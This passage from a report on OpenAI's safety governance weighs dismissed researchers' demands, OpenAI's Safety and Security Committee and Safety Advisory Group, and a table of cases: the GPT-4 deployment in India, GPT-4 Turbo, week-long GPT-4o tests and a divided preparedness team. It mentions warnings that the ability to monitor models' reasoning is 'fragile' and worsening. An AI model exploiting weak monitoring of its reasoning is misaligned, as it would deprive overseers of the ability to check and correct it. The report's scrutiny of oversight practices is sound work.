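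The researchers quoted Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had publicly called the ability to monitor models' reasoning "fragile" and said it was getting worse. They agree with him about the danger, but they wanted a limit on what the company may build. The SSC is better placed to impose one than the SAG, which only advises, though it is uncertain whether the SSC's powers extend to the design of a model still in training.

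Written rules for working with outside organisations would be the easiest request to grant, and OpenAI could adopt them without reconsidering the dismissals. After the next breach, an employee will probably again have to explain confidential systems to investigators. Without such rules, a cautious employee might reasonably tell them as little as possible.

### Broken rules, unclear rules and pressure

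| Case | Main evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Campbell's sworn testimony | A rule broken by Microsoft, if Campbell is right |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's sworn testimony, which Sutskever's memo does not independently support | An unclear rule, and a claim that Altman misstated how it applied |
| GPT-4o tests | Anonymous employees and a preparedness representative, who agree on the single week | A rule followed under pressure |
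| Warnings about monitoring | Emails seen by The New York Times | Pressure, with no clear rule to resist it |
| Preparedness team | OpenAI's own statement | No rule broken, because the current framework doesn't require a team |
| Dismissed researchers | Their own letter | Unclear rules, on their account |

The India deployment is the only case here that looks like a plain breach of a safety procedure, and the evidence suggests Microsoft was responsible. This only partly favors OpenAI, because its own procedures required little. It could test GPT-4o in a week without breaking its framework, which set no minimum testing time. It could also leave dangerous tests unmonitored and divide up the preparedness team, because its published rules did not clearly forbid either.
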